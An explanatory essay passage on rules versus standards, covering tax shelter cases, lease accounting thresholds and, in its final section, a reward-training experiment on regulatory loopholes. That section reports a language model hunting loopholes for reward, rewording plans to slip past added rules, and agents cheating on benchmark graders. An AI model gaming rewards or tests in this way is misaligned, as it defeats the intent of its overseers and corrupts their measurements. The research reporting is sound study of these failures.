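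The arithmetic supports the first half of this diagnosis. Suppose a scheme saves $10 million, and the taxpayer has to repay the money plus a penalty if the IRS finds the scheme and wins. Ignoring fees and interest, a taxpayer who doesn't mind risk gains on average as long as the chance of losing is below

1 / (1 + penalty rate).

Without a penalty, the scheme is profitable on average whenever the chance of losing is below 100%. A 20% penalty lowers that break-even point only to 83%, and a 40% penalty lowers it to 71%. At even odds and a 40% penalty, the scheme is still worth $3 million on average. A vague standard with modest penalties and few audits therefore does little to discourage a taxpayer who considers only the average payoff, although one who dislikes risk or worries about publicity will be more careful.

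*Otay*, a Tax Court decision from February 2026, shows how much protection professional advice used to give. Two brothers who developed land in California had used an accounting method that postponed tax on their partnership's profits. In 2007 the partnership calculated an increase of $867 million in the tax cost of its assets. When it closed in 2012, that increase gave it a deduction of more than $743 million, enough to cancel the postponed profits. The IRS disallowed $713.8 million of the deduction, first citing the partnership anti-abuse regulation and later citing other grounds.

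The Tax Court found the calculation illogical. It showed the partnership's main owner with negative capital of $912 million in a business with only $28 million of assets on its balance sheet. The court also held that the transaction lacked economic substance, whether or not the calculation was correct, according to Grant Thornton's *Tax Court sides with IRS in related party basis shifting case*. Holland & Knight's *No $713 Million Deduction in Partnership Basis-Shifting Transaction* (2026) reports that the court disallowed the deduction but imposed no penalty, because the taxpayers had relied in good faith on detailed opinions from three firms.

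The transactions in *Otay* predated the 2010 statute. RSM's *Tax Court rejects basis play in Otay* warns that taxpayers now face much harsher rules, with a 20% penalty on underpayments from transactions that lack economic substance. The rate is 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts, and good-faith reliance on advice is no defence. An opinion letter therefore no longer protects against the penalty, but on the arithmetic above, the gamble is still a bad one only if the chance of detection is high.

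Weisbach agreed that disclosure and penalties would do no harm, but he thought they missed the main problem, which was that many shelters would win in court. In *Cottage Savings*, a savings bank exchanged interests in one set of mortgages for interests in a nearly identical set to report a loss. Weisbach wrote that "absolutely nothing happened except for tax," yet the bank won in the Supreme Court. A utility that avoided withholding tax by borrowing through a paper company in the Netherlands Antilles also won, and Congress had to change the law. Public companies' shelters were also fairly easy to find, because the companies had to report large differences between their tax losses and their published accounts.

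Project Soy fits Weisbach's account better than Canellos's. Liberty Global paid the tax on its original return and then sued openly for a refund, which suggests that its plan did not depend on avoiding attention.

These cases also weaken the claim that courts will adapt a standard to each new scheme. Judges can do so, but they can also read the tax code literally, and their decisions gradually make the standard more like a rule. Levmore describes judges turning vague statutes into rules, or at least into safe harbours, which are specified arrangements that a taxpayer can use without risk. This saves work for later taxpayers and officials, but it also gives tax planners something precise to design around.

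The inquiry into purpose has its own weakness, because planners can supply a purpose. Weisbach mentions a scheme in which companies effectively bought foreign tax losses, with a "trumped-up business purpose". After *Liberty Global*, the law firm Crowell published advice for taxpayers titled *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win*. Much of that documentation will be honest. But companies that have read the decision are unlikely to write "mismatch" in their planning papers, so examiners will learn less from those papers.

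### Can purpose separate shelters from ordinary planning?

An anti-abuse standard depends on somebody being able to tell what the detailed rules were for. In *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, Choi (2022) argues that the purpose of the rules often can't separate a shelter from planning that everyone accepts. His example of a shelter is a transaction by the toolmaker Black & Decker. The company put $561 million in cash into a new corporation, along with about $560 million of liabilities that might come due later. It then sold the corporation for its value of about $1 million. Under the literal rules, the shares had a tax cost of $561 million, so Black & Decker claimed a loss of about $560 million, paid no tax on its income for the year and claimed a refund of $57 million.

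Many commentators said the loss should fail because Congress had never contemplated such a use of the provisions. Choi replies that Congress hadn't contemplated plenty of legitimate transactions either. In a "double-dummy" merger, the shareholders of two existing companies exchange their shares for shares in a new holding company. They avoid tax by using a provision for people setting up new corporations, although the code has a separate section for mergers. A business that pays January's rent in December can often deduct it a year early. And since 1996 many businesses have been able to tick a box on a form to choose whether the IRS taxes them as corporations or partnerships. Choi finds no clear support for any of these in the purpose of the relevant statutes, yet all three are settled law.

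The economic substance tests answer part of this objection. A double-dummy merger combines two businesses, so it should pass easily. The tick-box election is harder because it changes nothing except tax, so it would fail both tests if a court applied them. The court would first have to decide whether the doctrine applies to such a choice, and the 2010 statute gives little help. It only requires courts to decide when the doctrine is "relevant" as they would if Congress had never passed the statute.

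The judges in *Liberty Global* disagreed on this question, in a case where one of the steps was an election of this kind. The majority accepted that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the provisions mechanically to get a benefit Congress didn't intend. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that the court judged Project Soy as an integrated whole, even if some of its steps would have been unobjectionable alone. That stops a company from hiding a scheme inside a series of ordinary steps. But as Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) points out, the outcome then depends heavily on where the transaction begins and ends. Ann's economic position changes if the transaction is her whole exchange with Ben, but hardly changes if it is only the detour through the partnership.

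The majority's approach also has Choi's problem, because it requires a court to know what Congress intended. This was easy in Liberty Global's case because the company never argued on appeal that Congress had wanted the 2017 law to work as Project Soy used it. A court deciding about an unusual merger may find nothing in the record to show what Congress wanted.

Choi would rather have officials admit they are making policy. He proposes that the Treasury use its own judgment about good tax policy when it writes guidance for future transactions, and that courts mostly apply established doctrines to past ones. This gives taxpayers more warning, but it also restores planners' advantage of seeing the guidance before they act.

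### Lost certainty and official discretion

In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global* before all its judges. Judge Eid, joined by two other judges, objected in a dissent included in full in the order that the majority's test left too much to courts and the government when taxpayers needed clarity. Eid would first ask whether courts had traditionally applied the economic substance doctrine to the kind of provision at issue. The Tax Court took that approach in *Patel v. Commissioner*, a case about small insurance companies that business owners set up for themselves. It required a separate decision on whether the doctrine was relevant, but still found that the arrangements lacked economic substance (EY, *Tax Court requires relevancy determination when applying economic substance doctrine*, 2026).

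The *Patel* approach gives taxpayers more notice, and the weak scheme in that case still failed. But under it, planners can search for provisions to which no court has yet applied the doctrine. The 2017 law was only a year old when Liberty Global designed its plan, so courts could hardly have built up a tradition of decisions about it.

Law firms have criticized the majority's test. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* says the decision gives no meaningful guidance and is in tension with the Tax Court's. Crowell adds that IRS examiners had already begun to raise the doctrine more often without clear instructions about when it was relevant. A litigator quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) expects the IRS to become more aggressive. These critics mostly advise or represent taxpayers,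 and the litigator's organization had supported Liberty Global in court. Their concern is still fair, because an examiner can raise the doctrine against a company that did nothing wrong, and the company may give up a legitimate deduction rather than spend eight years finding out whether a court agrees.

Weisbach answers that uncertainty isn't always bad. Businesses already cope with uncertain weather and vague duties of care, and he sees no reason why uncertainty about tax should be worse. He argues that even a much stronger doctrine would pose little threat to ordinary transactions with a business purpose and real risk, and that Congress could correct the mistakes. This is persuasive for Project Soy, where the company itself conceded that most of the steps had no purpose other than tax, but less so for a small firm that can't afford three tax opinions or a lobbyist.

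### When a standard invites strategic conduct

*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) shows that a standard, like the rules discussed so far, can give people a reason to act strategically. In its example, a regulator wants banks to hold more capital if they can do so cheaply, but doesn't know their costs. Under a rule, the regulator has to guess the right level, while under a standard it tells banks to take due care, watches what they do, and then decides how much capital was enough.

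This can work well with many small banks, because their choices reveal what capital costs them and no single bank can influence the result. A large bank, however, can influence the regulator's decision by starting with too little capital. Suppose extra capital is worth 10 to the public and costs the bank 6 to raise at the start but 12 to raise later. A rule that requires the capital from the start produces a net benefit of 4. Under the standard, the bank can start without it, knowing that a regulator that cares about total welfare won't later require capital that costs 12 and brings a benefit of only 10.

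Kotowski and colleagues conclude that this kind of posturing doesn't work against rules, but their model assumes perfect enforcement. They acknowledge that this assumption leaves out the rule avoidance described in Weisbach's 1999 article, so the model can't show that rules are harder to exploit overall. The large bank's tactic would also be less useful in a case like Project Soy. A court can deny a deduction without making the company rebuild anything, and the government already had Liberty Global's money by the time of the decision.

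## Lease accounting: percentage tests compared with general principles

Partnership tax adds a general standard to detailed rules, which makes it hard to tell what effect each has separately. Lease accounting makes the comparison easier. For decades, American companies used percentage tests to decide whether a lease belonged on the balance sheet, while companies under the international rules applied general wording to much the same contracts. Researchers have compared the two groups' published accounts and tested both wordings on accountants in experiments.

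### Why a company may want a lease off its balance sheet

An airline that borrows money to buy a plane shows both the plane and the loan on its balance sheet. An airline that rents a plane for most of the plane's useful life has a similar obligation to keep paying. Under the old rules, it could often leave that obligation in the footnotes by classifying the contract as an operating lease, or ordinary rental. A contract that was really a way of financing a purchase was a capital lease (a finance lease in the international rules) and went on the balance sheet.

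An IFRS Foundation paper describes a 1991 calculation by Imhoff and colleagues for seven American companies that leased heavily. Putting their operating leases on the balance sheet would have raised their debt-to-equity ratio by 191% and cut their return on assets by 34%.

Leaving operating leases off the balance sheet may not fool lenders, who can read the footnotes. But a loan agreement may limit a borrower's debts using a definition that excludes those leases. Li, Sun and Tseng (2023) conclude that lenders are unlikely to make accounting choices their first priority when writing these contracts. Lenders that have suffered from another borrower's accounting fraud are more likely to count the leases as debt.

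Companies also lease for reasons unrelated to how their accounts look. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel found that business strategy was the main influence on the use of operating leases. American bankruptcy law treats such leases as rentals, so the owner of the equipment may avoid the court proceedings that tie up a lender. An operating lease is therefore weak evidence that the parties designed the contract around the accounting rules.

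### A lease that reaches 89%

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the American rules, set the percentage tests in 1976. insightsoftware's *Capital Lease* reproduces the four tests, and a lease that met any one of them was a capital lease. The international standard of the same period, IAS 17, classified leases by the substance of the transaction and listed similar situations as indicators.

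| | US tests | IAS 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the lease | 75% or more of the asset's economic life | The "major part" of its economic life |
| Present value of the minimum payments | 90% or more of the asset's fair value | "Substantially all" of its fair value |
| Ownership | Passes to the user by the end | Same |
| Option to buy | At a bargain price | Same |

Suppose a company leases a $1 million machine for seven years, 70% of its expected ten-year life, and pays rent at the end of each year. At a discount rate of 8%, a yearly rent of $172,865 has a present value of $900,000, exactly 90% of the machine's value, so the lease goes on the balance sheet. If the rent is $170,944, the present value is $890,000 and the lease stays off the balance sheet.

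The machine's owner still has to recover the full $1 million with 8% interest, so it must count on selling the used machine for about $188,500 instead of $171,400. The company has shifted about $17,000 of resale risk to the owner and kept an $890,000 obligation out of its reported debts. If the company has $1 million of other debt and $1 million of equity, recording the lease would raise its debt-to-equity ratio from 1 to 1.89.

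Under IAS 17, an accountant would have to decide whether seven years out of ten is the major part of the machine's life. Many would say it is, and cutting the rent by $1,921 a year wouldn't change their answer.

Real leases came just as close to the line. In 2004, *How Leases Play A Shadowy Role In Accounting* described two leases that the railroad Union Pacific used for one building. The company guaranteed 89.9% of the construction costs in the first lease and 85% in the second. Neither lease was on its balance sheet, which showed about $8 billion of debt. The footnotes listed about $3 billion of operating-lease commitments. Both were synthetic leases, which FindLaw's *The Synthetic Lease* defines as financing contracts written to count as operating leases in the accounts and as loans for federal income tax.

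A company could sometimes keep a lease off its balance sheet without changing the contract, because the American tests set a precise threshold but didn't define every input to the calculation as precisely. The rent of $172,865 that reached exactly 90% at a discount rate of 8% reaches only 88.5% at 8.5%, so a company that could justify the higher rate could keep the original terms. IASB's *Examples–Lessee and Lessor Accounting Models*, a staff paper for the international board and the FASB, notes that the two parties to a lease could classify it differently under the same criteria if they assumed different discount rates or fair values. The 90% test also didn't apply if nobody could objectively determine the property's fair value, and according to *Is Lessee Accounting Working?*, companies renting part of a building uniformly asserted that nobody could.

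### Experiments with financial executives

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers classified a hypothetical lease. Some applied the 75% test, and others had to judge whether the lease covered the major part of the asset's life. Of the 49 executives given the percentage test, 61% kept the lease off the balance sheet, compared with 15% of the 47 given the vaguer wording.

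Executives given the vaguer wording also agreed with each other more, although supporters of precise rules usually say consistency is the main advantage of such rules. A strong audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's accounts) made executives less aggressive under the precise test but had no effect under the vague one. Agoglia and colleagues attributed the main effect partly to executives' fear that regulators would second-guess them and partly to concern for the lease's economic substance.

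In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues repeated part of this work with 135 experienced preparers of accounts from the United States and Bangladesh. Each played the controller of a company that would narrowly miss analysts' profit forecasts unless it kept a certain lease off the balance sheet. The lease ran for seven years, with an option to renew for an eighth. Participants had to judge whether the renewal rent was a bargain, in which case the eighth year counted towards the length of the lease.

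Hunter and colleagues also varied how the company paid its managers. Half the participants read that managers received stock they could sell at any time, and half read that managers had to hold their stock for at least five years. The table gives the average answer on a scale from 1 (definitely off the balance sheet) to 10 (definitely on it).

| | Stock can be sold at any time | Stock locked up for five years or more |
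|---|---|---|
| 75% test | 5.60 | 6.39 |
| "Major part" | 6.93 | 5.09 |

The vague wording produced more cautious answers when preparers had short-term pay, as in the earlier experiments, but less cautious answers when they had long-term pay. Hunter and colleagues suggest that preparers with long-term pay worried less about auditors and regulators, who concentrate on inflated short-term profits, and so felt freer to use the flexibility of the vague wording.

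The evidence that pay changed the effect of wording is stronger than the evidence that it reversed the effect. If pay made no difference to the effect of wording, the chance of seeing such a large difference between the two columns would be 2.6%. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that, if wording had no effect, the chance of seeing such a large gap between the wordings would be about 9% under short-term pay and about 15% under long-term pay. Across all 135 people, the wordings produced almost identical averages, 6.05 and 5.99. Hunter and colleagues also found no sign that fear of second-guessing by regulators explained the answers.

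People may also have been more cautious under the vague wording because they read it as a stricter limit. Participants who had applied "major part" took it to mean 63% of an asset's life on average, well below 75%. Adjusting for these readings left the results unchanged, but the evidence became weaker when Hunter and colleagues limited the vague-wording group to the 26 of 67 people who had put it between 70% and 80%.

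Hunter and colleagues describe an experiment outside accounting. Peytcheva (2018) showed people the well-known picture that looks like either a duck or a rabbit and rewarded them for classifying it as a rabbit. Precise and vague guidelines worked equally well when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people gave the rewarded answer under vague guidelines than under precise ones.

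All these experiments gave people a fixed case to classify. None let an executive shorten the lease or lower the rent until the lease fell under the threshold, which is the main way around a percentage test. The results may therefore underestimate the weakness of such tests.

### Published accounts under the two wordings

The accounts of real companies reflect redrafted leases. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins, Pasewark and Riley, 2012) compared 32 large companies that used the American rules with 32 similar ones that used the international rules. In 2008 and 2009, the median company put 3% of its leases on the balance sheet under the American rules and 10% under the international rules. Ten of the American-rules companies and four of the others put none there. The two groups leased about the same amount overall, so the amount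 of leasing doesn't explain the gap. But differences between the companies' legal systems, and IAS 17's extra criterion for specialized assets, could explain some of it.

*The standard-setters' toolkit* (Henderson and O'Brien, 2017) better separates the effect of a rule's wording from the effect of the country, because it follows companies through a change of rules. It covers retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, mainly over the years when Australia and the United Kingdom adopted the international standards. Neither an explicit duty to apply a principle nor the absence of percentage tests materially increased the share of leases on the balance sheet.

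This is the most important contrary result, because it concerns real contracts and a change over time. It doesn't rule out an effect in companies that were already drafting leases around the threshold. Accountants who had learned to think in percentages may also have kept using them under the new wording. The ELFA, the American leasing industry's association, offers a simpler explanation. It argues that most operating leases arise "naturally", because commercial and tax law already require the owner to keep a meaningful interest in the equipment's later value. The association has an interest in saying so, but its argument fits both Henderson and O'Brien's result and Caskey and Ozel's.

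### What auditors let through

Executives first decide how to account for a lease, but an auditor can reject their decision. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe clients who had apparently tried to manipulate their reported earnings. The auditors recalled 515 attempts, involving many areas of accounting besides leases. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) reprints data on how often the auditors made clients correct their accounts. An attempt counts as structured if the client changed a contract or transaction, and as unstructured if the client relied on a judgment or an estimate.

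| | Unstructured attempts corrected | Structured attempts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Precise standard | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) |

When auditors and clients disagreed, a precise standard helped whichever side had complied with it. Auditors could point to the text when a client had broken a rule, which some clients seemed not to have known. But when a client had designed a transaction to fit the text, auditors were usually reluctant to argue that the transaction's substance was different. Under vague standards, auditors often gave way because they couldn't prove the client wrong.

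In this sample, auditors corrected 51% of attempts under precise standards and 39% under vague ones. This advantage depended on clients' limited use of structuring, which made up only 23% of attempts under precise standards. If the correction rates for structured and unstructured attempts had stayed the same, the advantage would have disappeared once about half of the attempts were structured. A precise rule may therefore work well against careless or badly informed people but poorly against those who can afford to redesign their transactions.

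These percentages come from the auditors' memory and include only the attempts they noticed. They also don't measure how often the standard discouraged clients from trying, which is the effect Agoglia and colleagues looked for.

### Vague wording and the threat of penalties

Older experiments in Nelson's review mostly contradict the findings of Agoglia and colleagues. Audit partners, for example, were more willing to accept a client's favoured treatment when the relevant standard was less precise. Nelson warns that most of these studies gave participants reasons to be aggressive. When a client instead exposed the auditor to a high risk of lawsuits, auditors in one experiment used the freedom of a less precise standard to be more conservative. Precise standards also leave room for interpretation. When tax preparers had to meet a stricter standard, they read the evidence more generously and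 ended up as aggressive as before.

Nelson therefore recommends combining standards too imprecise to offer a safe harbour with enforcement vigorous enough to make aggressive readings risky. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021) reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*. In the model, principles let reports carry more relevant information but are harder to enforce, so the case for them depends on the size of the penalties. *Do auditor judgment frameworks help in constraining aggressive reporting?* (Backof, Bamber and Carpenter, 2016) found that a framework for making judgments helped auditors resist aggressive reporting under both kinds of standard.

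The courts may not supply the threat that this combination needs. *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (Lim and Cheng, 2016) describes an experiment in which most mock juries found against an auditor who had accepted aggressive accounting that broke a precise standard, but most found for the auditor when the standard was imprecise. The paper also reports that plaintiffs in American shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2005 were more likely to cite areas of accounting with vaguer standards. A vague standard may therefore expose companies and auditors to more lawsuits while making each one harder for plaintiffs to win.

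Evidence from beyond leasing is also mixed. Lim and Cheng cite a study of companies in 20 countries that adopted the international standards in 2005. These companies showed more signs of smoothing their profits and were slower to report losses than companies elsewhere. Another study found that American companies relying more on principles-based standards reported earnings that better predicted their future cash flows.

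### Taking away the reward

Regulators could also make the threshold matter less instead of arguing about it. In a 2005 report on off-balance-sheet arrangements, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2005) listed discouraging transactions that companies designed mainly for accounting reasons as one of their goals. According to Mondaq's *Off-Balance Sheet Arrangements*, the staff blamed the percentage tests for leading companies to structure leases around them. The staff estimated that American-listed companies had about $1.25 trillion of future payments under operating leases that appeared only in footnotes. That total includes ordinary rentals as well as contracts like Union Pacific's.

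In early 2016, the international board and the FASB each issued a new standard that put most leases on the balance sheet. The international standard, IFRS 16, removed the distinction between the two types of lease for the companies that rent the assets. The American standard, ASC 842, kept the distinction, but FinQuery explains that it now mainly affects how a company records the expense.

Under ASC 842, the company with the $1 million machine has to record its $890,000 obligation even though the lease reaches only 89% of the machine's value. As an operating lease, the machine adds an expense of $170,944 each year. As a finance lease, it would add about $198,300 in the first year ($71,200 of interest and $127,143 of amortization) and less each year after that, with the same total over seven years. Staying under 90% therefore still raises first-year profit by about $27,400, but the company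 can no longer keep a debt more than thirty times that size off its balance sheet.

The FASB's 1976 reform had the opposite effect on incentives. It moved capital leases from the footnotes to the balance sheet, which gave companies a reason to avoid that classification. Imhoff and Thomas (1988), whom Hunter and colleagues cite, found that companies with many capital leases then cut them significantly and increased their operating leases by a corresponding amount. The reform introduced balance-sheet reporting and the percentage tests together, so the study can't separate their effects. It does suggest that companies will redesign contracts when a classification becomes less favorable.

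The new standards still have edges, because leases of up to twelve months can stay off the balance sheet. But a company that needs a machine for seven years and rents it one year at a time risks the owner raising the rent or refusing to renew. Avoiding the new limit therefore changes the substance of the deal far more than cutting the rent by about 1% does.

### The percentages return as guidance

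Lim and Cheng describe a 2013 draft of the American standard that used the word "insignificant" in its tests for equipment leases. The final standard, ASC 842, instead used "major part" and "substantially all", wording close to IAS 17's. Under its implementation guidance, one reasonable approach is to treat 75% or more of the asset's remaining life as the major part, and 90% or more of its fair value as substantially all. A company may use another reasonable approach, but a company that uses 75% and 90% can cite the FASB's own guidance to its auditor.

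Generally worded standards tend to collect details over time. Wynder, Baxter and Laing (2012) note that many of IAS 17's indicators were added to catch leases that companies had structured to avoid being classified as finance leases. Nelson suggests that international standards looked more principles-based than American ones partly because they were newer and had had less time to accumulate rules.

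IFRS 16 has acquired a numerical threshold in the same way. It lets companies leave leases of "low value" assets off the balance sheet. The standard doesn't define "low value", but Deloitte's *Differences Between U.S. GAAP and IFRS Accounting Standards* points out that the board's published explanation refers to assets worth $5,000 or less when new. The figure applies to each asset separately, so a company could lease 10,000 laptops worth $2,000 each and keep the payments on $20 million of equipment out of its reported debts.

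## Language models trained to maximize reward inside written regulations

American accounting rules took forty years to get from the percentage tests of 1976 to a standard that put most leases on the balance sheet. SocioHack, an experiment from June 2026, simulates the same cycle of loophole and amendment in ten rounds. Its researchers trained a language model to maximize its score under a written regulation, and each time the model exploited a gap, they added a rule. The experiment combines written rules, as in the tax and export cases, with trial-and-error training, as with the robots.

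### How the simulation works

The researchers wrote 72 environments, each describing a system of rules, in three groups:

- **Historical (32):** real regulations as they stood before known amendments, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy, airline tickets and the salary cap in American basketball.
- **Synthetic (20):** invented regulations in realistic institutions, each with one or two planted loopholes. In one, a school system rewards high graduation rates, so schools can gain by getting weak students to leave.
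- **Fictional (20):** the synthetic environments again, moved to settings such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, with the same points and mechanics.

Each round has five steps:

1. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, reads the background, its role, the current rules and a list of ways to gain or lose points. The prompt asks for a high score and doesn't mention loopholes.
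2. Qwen writes six plans in ordinary English.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash works out which actions each plan involves and what they would lead to, using mechanics that Qwen can't see. It then adds up the points.
4. Training makes the plans that scored above the average of the six more likely.
5. When a plan succeeds by exploiting a gap, Gemini writes a rule against it, and Qwen sees that rule in the next round.

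Ten rounds produce 60 plans per environment. In the airline environment, a traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and fifty points for arriving. One of Qwen's plans was to book a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and get off at the connection. The plan also included taking only hand luggage, since checked bags go on to the final city, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off the booking.

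Nothing in the score represents what the airline or the regulator wanted, so training gave Qwen no incentive to pursue it. The scoring may also have put honest plans at a disadvantage. In a sample of 64 plans, Gemini recorded no action for 18, because they described legitimate conduct that wasn't on its list of actions. If such plans earn few points, training will push harder towards exploits than a real market would.

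### Rediscovering old loopholes

For the historical regulations, the researchers held back the amendments that real authorities later made or proposed. They then used Gemini to judge whether each of Qwen's successful plans exploited the gap that one of those amendments addressed. Recall is the share of amendments that at least one plan matched, and precision is the share of plans that matched an amendment.

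The table compares training with three kinds of search that leave the model unchanged, each with the same limit of 60 plans. "Sampling" draws all the plans at once. "Growing rules" shows the untrained model a growing list of rules like the one the trained model sees. "Evolution" repeatedly combines and alters high-scoring plans.

| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
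|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61.3% | 90.9% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Sampling | 53.8% | 84.3% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Growing rules | 42.8% | 79.3% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolution | 53.4% | 78.7% | 52.4% | 59.5% |

Training did best on the historical regulations, but its lead in recall is modest. If every environment had ten amendments, as the airline one does, training would find about six per environment, and sampling from the untrained model would find a little over five. So the model could probably have found most of the loopholes that training found without being rewarded for finding them.

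Broad plans also score high on recall. Gemini matched the single airline plan to nine of the ten amendments, partly because the plan lists many money-saving tips. One of these is comparing fuel surcharges, which doesn't circumvent a regulation.

### Did the model already know the loopholes?

The historical loopholes are in public documents, so Qwen's pretraining data probably covered many of them, which would explain why it did so well before the reward training. Four other open models, most of them smaller, recovered 46% to 52% of the amendments after the same training, slightly less than Qwen recovered without it. A model's initial knowledge and abilities therefore seem to matter at least as much as the reward training.

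Training also lost its lead outside the historical set, scoring slightly behind evolution on the synthetic regulations and well behind sampling on the fictional ones. The researchers attribute this to the design of the invented environments. Each concentrates on one planted loophole, so further rounds can add little once a method has found it. Real regulations have many separate gaps, so a model that keeps adapting has more to find. This explanation is plausible, but a model that remembers famous cases would produce the same pattern.

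Some evidence suggests that memory is not the whole explanation. The untrained model found 61% of the loopholes in the fictional environments, which have no legislative history to remember. A model trained only on the historical regulations also did better on the fictional ones than a model trained directly on them, by more than 15 percentage points, which suggests it had learned something general about looking for gaps. But that figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, and picking the best version overstates the gain.

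Memory probably explains much of the 54% that the untrained model found. It explains less of the 7.5 points that training added, since both methods began with the same knowledge, although training might have drawn out more of it. Regulations whose loopholes became known after Qwen's training data ended would make a cleaner test.

### Pharmaceutical patents

The historical environment on drug patents starts from the Hatch-Waxman Act, a 1984 American law that made it easier to sell generic copies of medicines. When the original maker sues a generic company over a patent, the regulator generally must delay approval of the copy for up to 30 months. Original makers found they could get more delays by listing more patents. In 2003 Congress limited them to one delay per generic application.

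They could also pay a generic company to settle the lawsuit and stay off the market for a while. In 2013 the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* that antitrust law applies to these settlements. Another tactic is to move patients to a slightly altered version of the drug shortly before the original loses its protection. Bills to restrict this tactic are still before Congress.

The rules that accumulated during training followed roughly the same order. The earliest blocked repeated 30-month delays, the next capped payments and delays in settlements, and later ones dealt with altered versions of a drug. The researchers present this as the model repeating the history of the law and then going beyond it. But Gemini wrote those rules, and it has probably read about the 2003 law too. Congress hasn't passed the bills, but they reflect a public debate, so a model could also know about them. The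 researchers call the match in order a tendency, because the search follows reward rather than dates.

### Larger penalties and other changes to training

Raising the penalties for bad outcomes, the obvious defence, delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many loopholes Qwen eventually found. The researchers tested this by multiplying the penalties in every historical environment by values from 0 to 20. In the social media environment, for example, a post earns one point per 1,000 views and 20 for reaching its audience, while a removed post loses 10 points and a suspended account loses 100.

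This makes sense if a good loophole avoids the penalty. A post that gets 50,000 views without breaking a written rule earns 70 points. The platform never removes it, so it still earns 70 when the penalty for removal is 200 points.

Penalties can work when they apply to the exploit itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies a setting where researchers can check whether a model solved a problem or only got the reward for solving it. A penalty on detected cheating reduced the cheating while honest performance kept improving. On a separate set of programming problems, larger penalties cut the cheating rate from 38% to 15%. SocioHack had no equivalent check, and a regulator who hasn't yet noticed a loophole also lacks one.

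The researchers also tested standard ways of restraining training, using three regulations on insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. Average recall was 70% without any restraint. Making Qwen's writing less random lowered it to 57%, the lowest figure for any setting. With ten amendments per regulation, that is a drop from 21 loopholes to 17, which could easily be chance. Reducing randomness works by making the model try fewer different ideas, so it would presumably miss good honest ones as well.

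With another restraint, which penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour, recall stayed between 67% and 73%. The penalty could hardly have helped much, because the original model already found more than half of the loopholes in the historical set.

### Asking the model to check itself

When the researchers asked Qwen whether its own successful plans were exploitative, it flagged 37% of them on average. It was fairly reliable when a plan used openly legal or ethical language, but it tended to miss plans that relied on an ambiguous procedure or on how two institutions interact.

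A check like this is weak against a search through many plans, as in the example of the 100 unsafe options. If each exploitative plan had an independent 63% chance of passing, at least one of six would pass 99.7% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the same blind spots let the same kinds of plan through, and rewarding an optimizer for passing the check gives it an incentive to produce those kinds.

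Refusals were an even weaker safeguard. Qwen often refused when the researchers bluntly asked it to hack the system and find a loophole, but it almost never refused when the prompt asked for a high score, even though many of the resulting plans exploited loopholes. Refusal depended on the request's wording. Even among the blunt requests, Qwen refused far more often in the synthetic environments than in the fictional ones, which have the same loopholes under invented names.

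### A hundred rounds of new rules

The researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five historical environments. The pass rate in the table is the share of final-round plans that still succeeded.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Rules at the end | Round with the best score | Final pass rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
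| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

New loopholes kept appearing for most of the run. According to the researchers, many of Gemini's rules banned the visible features of a plan but not the underlying mechanism, so later plans used the same mechanism, described in language that fit the new rule. This happened in both the drug patent and credit card environments.

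In an invented example, a drug company loses $100 million in profit each month that a generic competitor is on the market, and the competitor earns $20 million. For each month the competitor waits, any payment between $20 million and $100 million makes both companies better off. A rule against cash settlements leaves that joint gain of $80 million a month in place. The company can overpay the competitor for ingredients instead, and if a rule forbids that, it can overpay for marketing. This is the nearest unblocked strategy again, and here a language model writes both the strategies and the prohibitions. A rule that removed the gain from delay would deal with all three kinds of payment.

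The accumulated rules, or the training itself, seem to have made exploitation less profitable, though they didn't end it. In the table, four of the five environments ended with a pass rate of zero, and the best scores mostly came early. In the airline environment, no later round scored higher than the first. Each round had only six plans, so the final pass rate is a rough measure.

Repeated patching has worked much better elsewhere. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a tool that looks for ways to cheat on tests of AI agents, patches the flaws it finds and searches again. Three rounds largely eliminated cheating on four of the better-designed tests. The tests that stayed secure kept the agent well separated from the grader, scored answers by a fixed procedure and accepted them only in a strict format. Others, including the coding test SWE-bench Verified, were still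 very easy to cheat on after one round.

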